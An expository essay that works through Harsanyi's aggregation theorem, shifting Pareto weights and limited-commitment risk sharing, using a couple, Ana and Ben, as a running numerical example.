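# Harsanyi aggregation and shifting Pareto weights: whether subagents who cannot bind themselves form one expected-utility maximizer

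## Subagents, expected utility and Pareto weights

A composite is an agent whose choices result from an arrangement among smaller agents, called subagents, each with its own utility function. A couple running one household budget is a composite, and so are two farming families who help each other through bad harvests. Some people also think of a single human being as a composite, made up of a handful of drives that have to settle among themselves what the person does. One can ask whether any of these composites has a utility function too, or whether only its subagents do.

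The usual starting point is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each subagent maximizes expected utility, that the composite they form does too, and that the composite prefers any option that every subagent prefers. Then the composite must rank its options by a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities, with fixed weights. But economists who study households and villages have modeled the best bargain possible when nobody can hold the parties to it, and in their models the weights change. If a party's prospects outside the arrangement improve enough, that party gets more weight from then on. Is such a composite still one agent with one set of goals? If its goals shift, could an outsider make money from the shifts by trading with it?

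Ana and Ben, who live together and pool their income, will do for an example while the terms are new.

### Lotteries and utility numbers

Many of a couple's decisions have uncertain results. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, call it a prospect and give the example of leaving home without an umbrella when rain and sunshine are equally likely, which gives an even chance of getting wet or staying dry. The probabilities may be objective chances, as in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's founding work of 1944, or an agent's degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that the formalism fits either reading. If the probabilities are degrees of belief, Ana and Ben could disagree about them, but for now we assume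 that they agree.

The textbook way of handling risk comes down to four axioms about how an agent ranks lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: rankings carry over, so that if A is no worse than B, and B no worse than C, then A is no worse than C.
- Continuity: if one lottery is better than a second, which is better than a third, then some gamble between the best and the worst beats the middle one, and some other gamble between them loses to it.
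- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, at the same odds, leaves their ranking unchanged.

A further technical assumption is that a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries is as good as the single lottery one gets by multiplying the probabilities.

Independence is the least obvious of the four, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk say it is the one that critics of Harsanyi tend to deny. Suppose Ana would rather spend a week in the mountains than in the city. A rail strike might cancel the trip and leave her at home, and the strike is equally likely whichever trip she books. Independence implies that she should still book the mountains, because the strike adds the same chance of staying at home to both options.

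If an agent's rankings satisfy all these conditions, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility, using the same utility function throughout.

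Gustafsson and Kowalczyk construct utilities from odds, and their procedure also works for Ana's holidays. Suppose that, of all the options, she likes a week at the seaside best and a week at home least. We assign the seaside utility 1 and home utility 0. We then offer her a choice between the mountains for certain and a gamble between the seaside and home, and adjust the odds until she doesn't care which she gets. If that happens at a 70% chance of the seaside, the mountains have utility 0.7. Continuity guarantees that there is such a point. Suppose the same method gives the city utility 0.5.

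Independence lets us replace the mountains and the city with the gambles on the seaside that she finds equally good. An even chance of the mountains or the city then becomes a half chance of a 70% shot at the seaside and a half chance of a 50% shot, which is 60% overall. The mixed lottery therefore has a utility of 0.6, the average of 0.7 and 0.5. Expected utility is an average because the utilities came from probabilities, and probabilities combine this way in a mixed lottery.

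The endpoints 0 and 1 were arbitrary. Setting the seaside at 30 and home at 10 would put the mountains at 24 and the city at 20, and the ranking of every lottery would stay the same. Multiplying a utility function by any positive constant and adding any constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, preserves the rankings and the relative distances between outcomes. The mountains are still 70% of the way from worst to best.

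So the numbers represent Ana's rankings and don't by themselves measure how happy she is. They also can't be compared with Ben's. If the mountains have utility 0.7 for both of them, they don't necessarily like the mountains equally, because each scale has its own zero and unit. Any rule for adding Ana's utility to Ben's therefore needs an exchange rate between their units, which their rankings don't provide.

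### The frontier and its slope

That exchange rate is the Pareto weight. We can plot each plan open to the couple as a point on a graph, with Ana's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis. Many of the plans are wasteful, meaning that some other plan would be better for one partner and no worse for the other. The rest form the outer edge of the set of points, called the Pareto frontier, along which one partner can gain only if the other loses.

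Suppose the couple has 100 a week to spend on separate things, and each one's utility is the square root of the money spent on them. (The square root makes each of them risk-averse, so an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth only as much as a certain 25.) Spending everything on Ana gives utilities of 10 and 0, an even split gives about 7.1 each, and the frontier is a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin.

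If the couple's choices maximize twice Ana's utility plus Ben's, all the points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. The line falls by two for every step to the right, because one more unit of utility for Ana makes up for two fewer for Ben. If you place a ruler on the graph at that slope and push it outward without turning it, the last point of the set it touches is the plan with the highest weighted total. That plan gives 80 to Ana and 20 to Ben, for a total of about 22.4, compared with 21.2 for the even split and 22.1 for 90 and 10. With weights of 3 to 1, the ruler is steeper and the split is 90 to 10.

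Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, set up the household this way. If μ is Ana's weight and Ben's is 1, the tangent to the frontier at the couple's chosen point has slope −μ. Only the ratio of the weights matters, since doubling both leaves the slope unchanged. Browning and colleagues say explicitly that no one thinks couples write down a weighted sum of their utilities and maximize it. They claim instead that if a couple wastes nothing, its choice will look as if it came from some pair of weights, however the two of them decide.

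Weights and plans match one-to-one only where the frontier curves smoothly. On a straight stretch, a single weight makes a range of plans equally good, and the slightest change in that weight moves the choice to one end of the stretch. At a sharp corner, a range of weights selects the same plan, so the weight can change without affecting what the couple does. No weight selects a plan inside a dent, but the couple can fill the dent by tossing a coin between the plans on either side, because the expected utilities from coin tosses at various odds lie on the straight line between the two.

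Economists mostly interpret a partner's Pareto weight as that partner's power. With a weight of zero Ana has no say, and as her weight rises the couple moves along the frontier in her favour. *Static and Intertemporal Household Decisions* (Chiappori and Mazzocco, 2017) describes a case where this interpretation fails. If one partner can transfer utility to the other at a constant one-for-one rate, the whole frontier is a straight line with slope −1, and the weights are equal however the couple divides the utility.

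The weight also depends on the arbitrary choice of utility scales. If we double all of Ana's utility numbers, the 80–20 split that used to need weights of 2 to 1 comes from weights of 1 to 1. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk can therefore state Harsanyi's theorem without weights, by choosing units that already include them and adding up the utilities. A constant weight is thus little more than a choice of units, but no single choice of units can absorb a weight that changes while both scales stay fixed.

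### Commitment and the outside option

So far Ana and Ben have picked one point, once. But couples stay together through events they can't predict, so they need a plan that covers each one. For example, if Ben loses his job, Ana covers the rent, and if Ana loses hers, Ben does. Both may like this plan when they make it, since both dislike risk. Once Ben has lost his job, though, only he gains from carrying it out.

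Subagents can commit if they will do what the plan assigns to them in every event, including events in which they would then rather not, usually because a court or some other outsider would make them. This is a strong assumption for a marriage. As Chiappori and Mazzocco put it, the spouses could not revise their original plan after ten years, whatever had happened in between. Browning and colleagues note that partners cannot commit not to divorce, although a marriage contract can make divorce expensive.

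Without a court to enforce it, an agreement lasts only while it suits everyone in it. Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, says that a party stops if and only if the immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of the gains from continuing. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) applies this principle to villages where families with good harvests help families with bad ones, typically with no written record and no legal means of getting anything back. A family with a good harvest helps because refusing would lose it the insurance it will need in its own bad years. A family that refuses may also face a reprimand from the village council. Ligon and colleagues observe that if such penalties were heavy enough, the families could insure each other fully, as they could with a court.

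None of this requires deceit. In Kocherlakota's *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing Without Commitment*, the two agents have perfect information about each other, but they can't bind themselves to future transfers, and that alone restricts what they can agree on.

A subagent's outside option is what it gets by leaving. For a spouse, this could be life after divorce or a marriage in which the two share a house but no longer cooperate; Chiappori and Mazzocco allow for both. The second is probably the better model for drives inside one person, which have nowhere else to go but might well stop cooperating. A participation constraint requires that staying be worth at least as much to a subagent as its outside option, at every point and in every event. Economists speak of limited commitment when plans have to meet such constraints, and call a plan constrained-efficient if no other plan that meets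 them all would be better for everyone.

Suppose Ana gets a promotion so good that she would do better alone than by staying on the couple's current terms. If there is still enough to gain from staying together, the best response is to change the terms. In Chiappori and Mazzocco's model, her Pareto weight rises by just enough to leave her indifferent between staying and leaving.

### One utility function or none?

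Suppose the couple preferred a flat near Ben's work before the promotion and prefers one near Ana's work afterwards. They could afford either flat both times, and neither Ana's nor Ben's tastes have changed. Which utility function describes the couple's preferences between the flats?

A group of subagents may have no single utility function if its Pareto weights shift. When a couple's weights are constant, Browning and colleagues can define a household utility function that values a basket of goods at the highest weighted total of their utilities the couple can get by dividing it. Anyone who saw only the couple's shopping would take them for a single consumer. But if the weights depend on prices and incomes, the utility function changes with them, and Browning and colleagues stress that the household's behaviour is no longer equivalent to standard utility maximization. *Why Not Subagents?*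 recounts a similar argument that a financial market of utility-maximizing traders has no utility function of its own, even though nobody can exploit it. The market's total holdings depend on which traders have grown rich, so two markets could face identical prices today and behave differently because of their pasts.

The other obvious answer is that the couple's goals haven't changed. When they made their plan, they had one pair of weights, and they used it to choose the best plan from those that neither of them would ever walk out on. That plan already included the clause for Ana's promotion. A shopper who buys less coffee after the price doubles hasn't changed her tastes, and on this view neither has the couple. The mathematics gives this some support. In Chiappori and Mazzocco's model, the household starts with fixed weights and a list of participation constraints. Chiappori and Mazzocco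 get a new weight only when they fold the constraints into the objective, which adds to Ana's original weight a term measuring how tightly her constraint binds. The same behaviour can therefore also be described with the original weights unchanged.

The comparison with coffee is weaker than it looks, however. The price of coffee is external to the shopper. Ana's new salary is also external to the couple, but they have to change their plans only because Ana would otherwise leave, and Ana is half of the agent whose goals are in question. The second answer looks right if her readiness to leave is one of the circumstances the composite has to cope with. But if it is part of the composite itself, then describing it as a constraint on a fixed set of goals assumes that the composite is a single agent, which is still in doubt.

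## What Harsanyi's theorem proves and what keeps the weights constant

If the couple is one expected-utility maximizer and respects whatever Ana and Ben agree on, its weights can't change. Harsanyi supplied most of the argument for this in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), but his theorem concerns a ranking that the couple holds at one moment. Showing that the weights stay the same for years takes two further assumptions, about how the couple treats its earlier plans and its past.

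### The premises and the conclusion

Take any list of outcomes and consider all the lotteries over them. Harsanyi's premises are these:

- Every subagent ranks the lotteries in line with the axioms of expected utility.
- The composite ranks the same lotteries in line with the same axioms.
- Whenever every subagent is indifferent between two lotteries, the composite is indifferent too. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

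Given the axioms, Ana, Ben and the couple each have a utility function. It follows from the three premises together that the couple's function has the form

couple's utility = a × Ana's utility + b × Ben's utility + a constant,

with the same a and b for every outcome and every lottery. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes this kind of aggregation as context-free, because the weights don't depend on the situation the composite is in or on the plan it is following.

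No sum or weight appears in the premises, so the fixed weights are a conclusion of the theorem. Someone who thinks that a composite with shifting weights can still be a single expected-utility maximizer therefore has to reject one of the premises.

Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, state the theorem as an equivalence. When the subagents and the composite all maximize expected utility, the composite satisfies Pareto indifference if and only if its utility is a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities, plus a constant.

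Harsanyi's theorem assumes that Ana, Ben and the couple all use the same probabilities, because they all rank the same lotteries and a lottery's probabilities are part of its definition. Pitis points out that the theorem fails when the subagents use different probabilities.

Pareto indifference is also weaker than it may look. It leaves the signs of the weights open, and Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, gives the extreme case of a composite whose utility is minus the sum of everyone's. Such a composite works against all its members, yet it is indifferent whenever they all are. To rule it out we need a stronger condition. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, condenses the version that John Weymark published in 1991, which has a condition for each case:

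| If the composite also satisfies this | then the weights are |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference only | of any sign |
| Whatever every subagent finds at least as good, the composite finds at least as good | zero or positive |
| The same, and if some subagent finds it strictly better, so does the composite | positive |

The last row gives the ex ante Pareto principle that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use. They note that Harsanyi worked with Pareto indifference and suggested the strong version in a footnote. Pitis keeps to indifference so that a composite can give a sociopath a negative weight. Positive weights are natural for subagents who are free to leave, and the rest of the argument assumes them.

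### Where the sum comes from

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem for two people with little mathematics, and their proof also applies to holidays. Suppose that Ana and Ben travel separately this year and that each cares only about their own trip. Ana's utilities are still 0 for home, 0.7 for the mountains and 1 for the seaside. Ben has the same best and worst options, and his utility for the city is 0.4.

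The couple has its own scale, with 0 for both at home and 1 for both at the seaside. Suppose Ana at the seaside with Ben at home is 0.6 on this scale, and Ben at the seaside with Ana at home is 0.4. (These must add up to 1, by the coin-toss argument below.) How good is it for the couple if Ana goes to the mountains and Ben to the city?

Both partners are indifferent between Ana in the mountains with Ben at home and a 70% chance of the seaside for Ana, with Ben at home either way. By Pareto indifference, the couple is indifferent too, so Ana in the mountains with Ben at home has utility 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for the couple. By the same reasoning, Ben in the city with Ana at home has utility 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

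The couple could use a coin toss in two ways. In the first, heads sends Ana to the mountains and Ben to the city, and tails leaves both at home. In the second, heads sends only Ana to the mountains, and tails sends only Ben to the city. Each has an even chance of their trip either way, so neither cares which method they use, and the couple is indifferent as well. The second method has an expected utility of 0.29 for the couple, the average of 0.42 and 0.16. The first must therefore also have an expected utility of 0.29. Since both staying at home has a utility of 0, sending both must have a utility of 0.58. This equals 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4, so the couple adds up Ana's and Ben's utilities with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

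The argument depends mainly on the comparison of the coin tosses, which commits the couple to not caring whether good luck comes to both partners together or to one at the other's expense, so long as each partner's own chances stay the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several critics who accept ex ante Pareto when the outcomes are certain but would rather deny it for uncertain prospects.

Hänni's proof covers any number of subagents and any finite list of outcomes. It has four steps:

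1. Write each utility function as a row of numbers, one for each outcome, and add a row consisting only of ones.
2. Suppose that the composite's row is not a weighted sum of these rows. Then part of it is left over, and this remainder is at right angles to every one of them. In other words, if we multiply the remainder by any of the rows, entry by entry, the products add up to zero.
3. Start from the lottery that makes all outcomes equally likely, and change the probabilities by a small multiple of the remainder. Because the remainder is at right angles to the row of ones, the changes add up to zero and the result is still a lottery. Because it is at right angles to the subagents' rows, nobody's expected utility changes.
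4. The composite's expected utility does change, because its own row contains the remainder. So the composite isn't indifferent although every subagent is, which contradicts Pareto indifference. There can be no remainder.

For example, suppose that each partner goes either to the seaside or nowhere, and that the couple scores an outcome by multiplying the two utilities, which gives 1 if both go and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally likely, the expected score is 0.25. Now suppose that "both" and "neither" each become ten percentage points more likely, and the two outcomes in which only one partner goes each become ten points less likely. Ana and Ben each still have a 50% chance of going, so both are indifferent to the change, but the couple prefers it because the expected score rises to 0.35.

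Harsanyi's conclusion still holds approximately if a composite comes close to satisfying Pareto indifference. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a composite approximately satisfies Pareto indifference if and only if its utility function is approximately a weighted sum of its subagents' utility functions.

### What the theorem leaves open

The 0.6 in the holiday example was arbitrary, and the proof would have worked with any other number, only with different weights. Harsanyi shows that the composite's utility is a weighted sum, but he doesn't identify the weights. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) start from this gap and add further axioms to determine the weights. One of these requires the group's ranking to stay the same when the individuals' preferences are swapped among them. The resulting rule scales each person's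 utility to run from 0 for the worst alternative to 1 for the best, then adds the results.

The weights also apply to only one set of utility functions. If Ana lost her taste for the mountains, Harsanyi's premises would still require the couple to use some fixed weights, but these could differ from the old ones. Amartya Sen objected to Harsanyi's utilitarian reading of the theorem on these grounds, and Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answered him with a version that covers different sets of utility functions. Mongin adds the condition that the ranking of two lotteries depends only on the utilities the individuals assign to those two. The same weights then apply whatever the individuals' utility functions are.

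Sen's gap does not help explain the weights in the earlier example of the two flats, because neither partner's tastes changed.

### One chosen point and a ranking of all lotteries

Harsanyi's theorem is easily confused with a much weaker fact about the Pareto frontier. If the set of available utility pairs has no dents, every point on its outer edge maximizes some weighted sum of the utilities. The ruler can always be tilted so that it touches that point without cutting into the set, and the line it then marks is called a supporting line. Such a line exists because the available pairs don't overlap with the pairs that would be better for both partners than that point, and a straight line can always separate two sets that have no dents and don't overlap.

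This supporting-line result requires of the couple only that they pick a Pareto-efficient point. They don't need to rank lotteries, satisfy independence, or know what they would do with any other set of options. The result shows only that some pair of weights would have led to that one choice.

Suppose that Ana and Ben will have either 100 or 200 a week to spend next year, with equal probability, and that each one's utility is again the square root of the money spent on them. They agree to split 100 as 80 for Ana and 20 for Ben, and to split 200 evenly. The first split corresponds to weights of 2 to 1, as before, and the second to weights of 1 to 1, so each split passes the test on its own.

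Taken together they are wasteful. Compare the plan with another one:

| | Ana / Ben if they have 100 | Ana / Ben if they have 200 | Ana's expected utility | Ben's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 80 / 20 | 100 / 100 | 9.47 | 7.24 |
| Alternative | 75 / 25 | 108 / 92 | 9.53 | 7.30 |

Before they know how much they will have, both of them prefer the alternative. Money does Ben more good, relative to Ana, when he has only 20, so he gains by taking a bit more then and giving some back in the good year. The partners can make such an exchange whenever the weights differ between two events and nothing stops them from shifting a little money between themselves in each. A couple that satisfies ex ante Pareto and can carry out any plan would therefore not choose the original one.

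The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing the gains from an agreement between two parties, is a famous case of the same gap. It always selects a point on the frontier, so every division it selects maximizes some weighted sum. But Peitler and Schlag show that no single ranking that satisfies the expected-utility axioms puts the Nash solution first in every bargaining problem.

The shifting weights in economists' models of couples and villages are, to begin with, weights of this undemanding kind. Economists infer them from the plan that the parties settle on at each point. Harsanyi's theorem bears on a separate question, which is whether those choices reflect a ranking of all lotteries, including ones the parties could never carry out.

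### From one ranking to constant weights over time

Let h be a history, meaning everything that has happened up to some date. Here h is the history in which Ana gets her promotion, which has a probability of one in four. Two plans, P and Q, are identical unless h occurs. If it does, P puts the couple in a flat near Ben's work and Q puts them in a flat near Ana's. Their expected utilities, given h, are as follows:

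| | Ana | Ben | Total with weights 1 to 1 | Total with weights 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (near Ben's work) | 7 | 6.5 | 13.5 | 20.5 |
| Q (near Ana's work) | 8 | 5 | 13 | 21 |

Suppose that at the outset the couple satisfies Harsanyi's premises, with a weight of a for Ana and b for Ben. The plans have the same results in the three cases out of four in which h doesn't occur, so those cases cancel. What remains is

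advantage of P over Q = ¼ × [a × (7 − 8) + b × (6.5 − 5)].

The probability of h multiplies the whole difference between P and Q, so it can't change the sign of that difference. The initial ranking of P and Q therefore depends only on the original weights and on what each partner can expect once h has happened. With weights of 1 to 1, P is better by 0.125.

Nothing so far determines what the couple will want when the promotion comes. We could apply Harsanyi's theorem again at that point, to the couple's ranking of the futures that are then open. This would give us weights a′ and b′, but no reason why they should match a and b. Pitis found the same thing in his framework. Once he no longer compared prospects that start from different histories, Harsanyi's theorem gave a set of weights for each history.

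Dynamic consistency and separability together keep the weights constant. Bommier and Zuber (2009), in *The Pareto principle of optimal inequality*, explain dynamic consistency, which they call time consistency, as sticking to a plan. An agent who expects to take an action in certain circumstances takes it when they occur. So the couple must still prefer P to Q at h. Separability requires the ranking at h to depend only on what can still happen, not on how much Ana has already enjoyed or on what the plan would have given Ben if she had been passed over.

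If both conditions hold, the couple has a single ranking of the futures open at h, and this ranking agrees with the initial one wherever two plans differ only after h. Suppose a and b were 1 to 1 but a′ and b′ were 2 to 1. The couple would then plan on the flat near Ben's work but choose the one near Ana's at h. Avoiding this particular reversal only requires Ana's weight to stay below one and a half times Ben's, where the preference between P and Q reverses. But preferences between other pairs of futures reverse at other ratios. Since only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, the couple agrees with its initial ranking on all pairs only if the ratio of a′ to b′ equals the ratio of a to b.

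The calculation uses utilities for whole lives, including the part before h. If a partner's lifetime utility is a sum over periods, that part is the same under both plans and drops out. But if Ana enjoys the mountains less because she went last year, the past still affects the couple's choice through her tastes, even though her weight hasn't changed. *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) shows that a composite respecting unanimity can be dynamically consistent and independent of its history only if the individual utilities are additive, and that it must then use a linear combination of them. The partners also need to be equally patient, because different discount rates make their relative weights drift over time.

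### How much of this depends on separability

The premises overlap. If the couple's initial ranking satisfies independence, whatever two plans have in common doesn't affect how the couple ranks them, and dynamic consistency makes the same true of the ranking at h. Conversely, Hayashi notes that under separability, dynamic consistency implies independence. Bommier and Zuber cite similar results, each of which needs some further condition. So a composite that gives up independence but always carries out its plans will usually have to give up separability too.

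A composite of this kind can still behave in an orderly way. Hayashi (2015), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, considers groups that carry out their earlier plans and respect unanimity, but may dislike inequality between their members' lifetime utilities. He also requires the form of the group's judgment to stay the same over time, although the weights may change. His axioms allow only two types of group. One adds up utilities with constant weights. The other dislikes inequality and reduces a member's weight exponentially as that member's past utility accumulates.

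To illustrate the second type, suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights, the inequality-aversion parameter is 0.1, and Ana has so far received 7 more units of utility than Ben (ignoring discounting). Her weight is then e^(−0.7) times his, or about half. The couple knew from the start that her weight would fall in this case, and this shift lets it carry out its original plan. If the couple must also ignore past utilities, Hayashi's result allows only constant weights.

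Hayashi also covers uncertainty, where a member's weight falls with the utility that the member would have received in events that didn't occur. There the inequality-averse group violates independence as well as separability. Hayashi thinks groups ought to look back in this way, which bears on the dispute over separability. His result shows that the derivation can't rely on dynamic consistency alone to keep the weights constant if the composite's initial ranking may violate independence. In his groups a member loses weight by having done well in the past, whereas Ana gained weight after her promotion because she could now do well elsewhere.

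### When the weights are unique

The same ranking implies the same weights only if the subagents differ enough. If Ana and Ben had identical tastes, weights of 2 to 1, 1 to 2 or 3 to 0 would all describe the same ranking, so it would be meaningless to say that the weights had shifted from one pair to another. With three subagents, the same problem can arise even if no two are alike, for example if the third's utility is always the sum of the other two's.

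Weymark's version of the theorem, in Pivato's summary, includes a condition that rules this out. For every subagent, there must be two lotteries where that subagent prefers one to the other and all the others are indifferent. The weights are then unique, except that we can multiply them all by the same number.

The condition also lets us measure the weights. Suppose one change would give Ana one unit of utility without affecting Ben, and another would give Ben one unit without affecting Ana. If Ana's weight is twice Ben's, the couple will be indifferent between a one-in-three chance of her gain and a two-in-three chance of his. If it takes a different ratio of chances to make the couple indifferent after the promotion, the weights have changed.

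This comparison requires the condition to hold among the futures still open at h, and it may not. Suppose Ana and Ben have made every decision that divides them, and all they have left to settle is something on which their tastes coincide. Any pair of positive weights then fits everything the couple could still do. A change in the weights would therefore change only our description of the couple, and we could not detect it from their choices.

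### The premises, one of which must fail

Suppose that a composite's weights do move between two histories, and that this is a change in how it ranks its options rather than in the weights we could read off a single constrained choice. Suppose also that its subagents are equally patient expected-utility maximizers with unchanged tastes, whose utilities add up over time, and that they differ enough at both histories for the weights to be unique. Then the composite must violate at least one of the five premises below. None of them mentions commitment. Ana's freedom to leave limits the plans that the couple can carry out, but it can move the weights in the couple's ranking only if one of these fails:

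- Common beliefs: the subagents and the composite assign the same probabilities to events, and revise them in the same way as they learn.
- The composite's axioms: at the outset and at every later history, the composite ranks all lotteries over the futures open to it in line with completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.
- Pareto: the composite is indifferent whenever all its subagents are, and prefers what they all expect to be better.
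- Dynamic consistency: when a history occurs, the composite still prefers the continuation that it preferred when it made its plan.
- Separability: the composite's ranking at a history depends only on what can still happen, and not on what its subagents have already received or would have received in other events.

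## How weights move when a subagent can walk away

Ana's promotion raised her weight just enough to keep her in the couple. Her weight may not stay there, because Ben could be promoted next, and then he might leave. Economists have worked out what happens under the best plan over a long series of such events, and for two people we can do the full calculation.

### A couple with uneven incomes

From now on, Ana and Ben are both self-employed. Each year brings one of three outcomes, which are equally likely whatever happened the year before.

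| | Ana's income | Ben's income |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is rich | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Equal incomes | 1 | 1 |
| Ben is rich | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Together they have 2 every year, and they can't save. Each one's utility is the natural logarithm of what they consume that year, so consuming 1 gives a utility of 0, consuming less gives a negative utility, and both dislike risk. They discount the future by a factor of 0.72 per year, so utility next year counts 0.72 times as much as utility now, and utility the year after counts 0.72 × 0.72 times as much. A discount factor this low suggests impatience, but it can also reflect the chance that the relationship will end for some unrelated reason, an interpretation Ligon and colleagues allow for their villages.

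A partner who leaves must live on their own income permanently. The three possible incomes have utilities of 0.405, 0 and −0.693, so living alone gives an average utility of −0.096 a year. An even split would give each partner an income of 1 every year, for a utility of 0. This split would be optimal if the partners had equal weights and a court could enforce the plan.

Without a court, the even split fails the first time anyone is rich. Suppose Ana is rich and has to hand over 0.5. If she leaves instead, she gets 0.4055 this year, and all her later years alone, discounted to the present, are worth 0.72/0.28 × (−0.0959) = −0.2466. Leaving is therefore worth 0.1589 in total, and staying on an even split is worth 0, so she leaves.

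### Participation constraints after every history

A plan specifies what each partner consumes after every possible history. With starting weights of a for Ana and b for Ben, the limited-commitment problem is to choose the plan that maximizes

a × Ana's expected lifetime utility + b × Ben's expected lifetime utility

subject to the couple's income and to a participation constraint for each partner after every history. Each constraint compares staying with leaving by expected discounted utility from that point on, including the current year.

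These constraints rest on the threat that Ana and Ben would live apart for ever after one refusal, even though both would gain by making up. Kocherlakota shows that sharing nothing is self-enforcing, because neither partner gains by giving to someone who will never give anything back. The threat is therefore believable, and since no self-enforcing outcome is worse, no other believable threat could support more sharing. Ligon and colleagues add that the couple doesn't have to carry out the separation. After a refusal they could go on sharing on the terms least favourable to whoever refused, which leave that partner no better off than alone. The other partner would then be getting the best deal available and would have no reason to renegotiate.

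What a partner would get alone doesn't depend on the plan, and both partners dislike risk. So if two plans meet all the constraints, a plan that always gives each partner the average of what those two give also meets them. The set of attainable utilities is therefore convex, and we can find the best plan with Lagrange multipliers.

### The multipliers add up

The Lagrangian method adds each constraint to the objective, multiplied by a number called its multiplier. The multiplier measures how much the weighted total would rise if the constraint were slightly looser. It is zero when the constraint is slack, meaning the partner would strictly prefer to stay. Let m₀, m₁, m₂, … be the multipliers on Ana's constraints along some history, each scaled by the probability of reaching that point and by the discounting up to it.

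Now consider Ana's consumption in year 3. It matters to the original objective, where its utility has weight a. It also helps to meet her constraint in year 3. But the constraints in years 0, 1 and 2 look forward too, and in each of those years the prospect of year 3 was part of what made staying worthwhile. The discount factors match, since a constraint in year 1 discounts year-3 utility by two years and is itself discounted by one. If we collect everything that multiplies Ana's utility in year 3, we get a + m₀ + m₁ + m₂ + m₃. In general,

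Ana's weight in year t = a + m₀ + m₁ + … + mₜ

and the same holds for Ben with b and his own multipliers. Koeppl (2014), in *Dynamic Contracts*, a set of lecture notes, does this rearrangement for a single household insured by a planner who can borrow and lend.

A subagent's effective weight is thus its initial weight plus the multipliers on all its constraints that have bound so far. The couple divides each year's income as if it were maximizing the sum of their utilities with these weights. At the maximum, moving a little money from one partner to the other doesn't change the weighted sum, so Ana's weight times her marginal utility equals Ben's weight times his. Both have logarithmic utility, so each partner's marginal utility is one divided by consumption, and the ratio of their consumption equals the ratio of their weights.

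The two constraints can't both bind in the same year unless neither partner gains from sharing. If Ana is indifferent to leaving and her future in the couple is at least as good as her future alone, she can't be consuming more than her own income now. The same goes for Ben. If both are indifferent, each must be consuming exactly their own income, and neither gains from sharing in later years. So in any year, at most one partner's weight rises, the one whose income is high enough to make leaving attractive.

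### The smallest move that keeps everyone in

Ligon and colleagues turn these conditions into a rule that needs no multipliers. Each state of incomes has an interval of weight ratios at which both partners are willing to stay. Each year, the couple keeps last year's ratio if it lies inside the interval for this year's incomes. Otherwise, the ratio moves to the nearest end of the interval, where one partner is indifferent between staying and leaving.

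The rule first appeared in Thomas and Worrall (1988). *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* models a risk-neutral firm and a risk-averse worker, either of whom can walk away at no cost and trade at the going market wage. Each market wage has an interval around it, and the contract wage changes by the smallest amount that brings it inside that interval. Contract wages vary less than market wages, and a high wage one year tends to be followed by a high wage the next.

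The intervals below are for Ana and Ben with a discount factor of 0.72. The ratio is Ana's weight divided by Ben's, which equals her consumption divided by his.

| | Ratio with no sharing | Lowest ratio at which Ana stays | Highest ratio at which Ben stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is rich | 3 | 1.355 | 3 |
| Equal incomes | 1 | 0.734 | 1.362 |
| Ben is rich | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.738 |

Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights, a ratio of 1. As long as their incomes are equal, this ratio lies within the interval and each consumes 1. The first time Ana is rich, the ratio has to rise to 1.355. She then consumes about 1.151 of the 2 available, and Ben consumes about 0.849. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are about 0.575 for Ana and 0.425 for Ben.

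We can check the 1.151 directly. Let h be the consumption of whoever was rich last, and 2 − h that of the other. Next year, the partner who was rich last keeps that position with a probability of two in three, because only a rich year for the other one ends it. If R is the expected discounted utility of the partner who was rich last, and P that of the other, then

R = ln(h) + 0.72 × (⅔R + ⅓P)

P = ln(2 − h) + 0.72 × (⅔P + ⅓R)

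To keep a rich partner from leaving, R has to equal 0.1589, the value of leaving found above. The smallest h that achieves this is 1.151. Of Ana's 0.1589, about 0.1405 comes from what she consumes this year and 0.0184 from the future.

P is −0.241. In an equal-income year, Ben would get −0.247 by leaving, so he narrowly prefers to stay. This matters because under the plan he now gives Ana 0.151 of his income of 1 and consumes the remaining 0.849.

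The couple goes on paying Ana after her rich year because she needs a certain total utility to stay, and a risk-averse person gets more utility from money spread over several years than from the same amount spent all at once. Kocherlakota describes the exchange as inducing the constrained agent to give up consumption today by promising more utility later. Ligon and colleagues also rule out giving her slightly less than 1.151 now in return for a still larger share later, because that would make her consumption more uneven than necessary.

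Over the long run, each partner is the one who was rich last in half of all years. Their average utility is the average of ln(1.151) and ln(0.849), which is about −0.012. This compares with the alternatives as follows:

| | Average utility per year | Steady consumption worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | −0.096 | 0.909 |
| Best plan with freedom to leave | −0.012 | 0.989 |
| Best plan with binding commitment | 0 | 1 |

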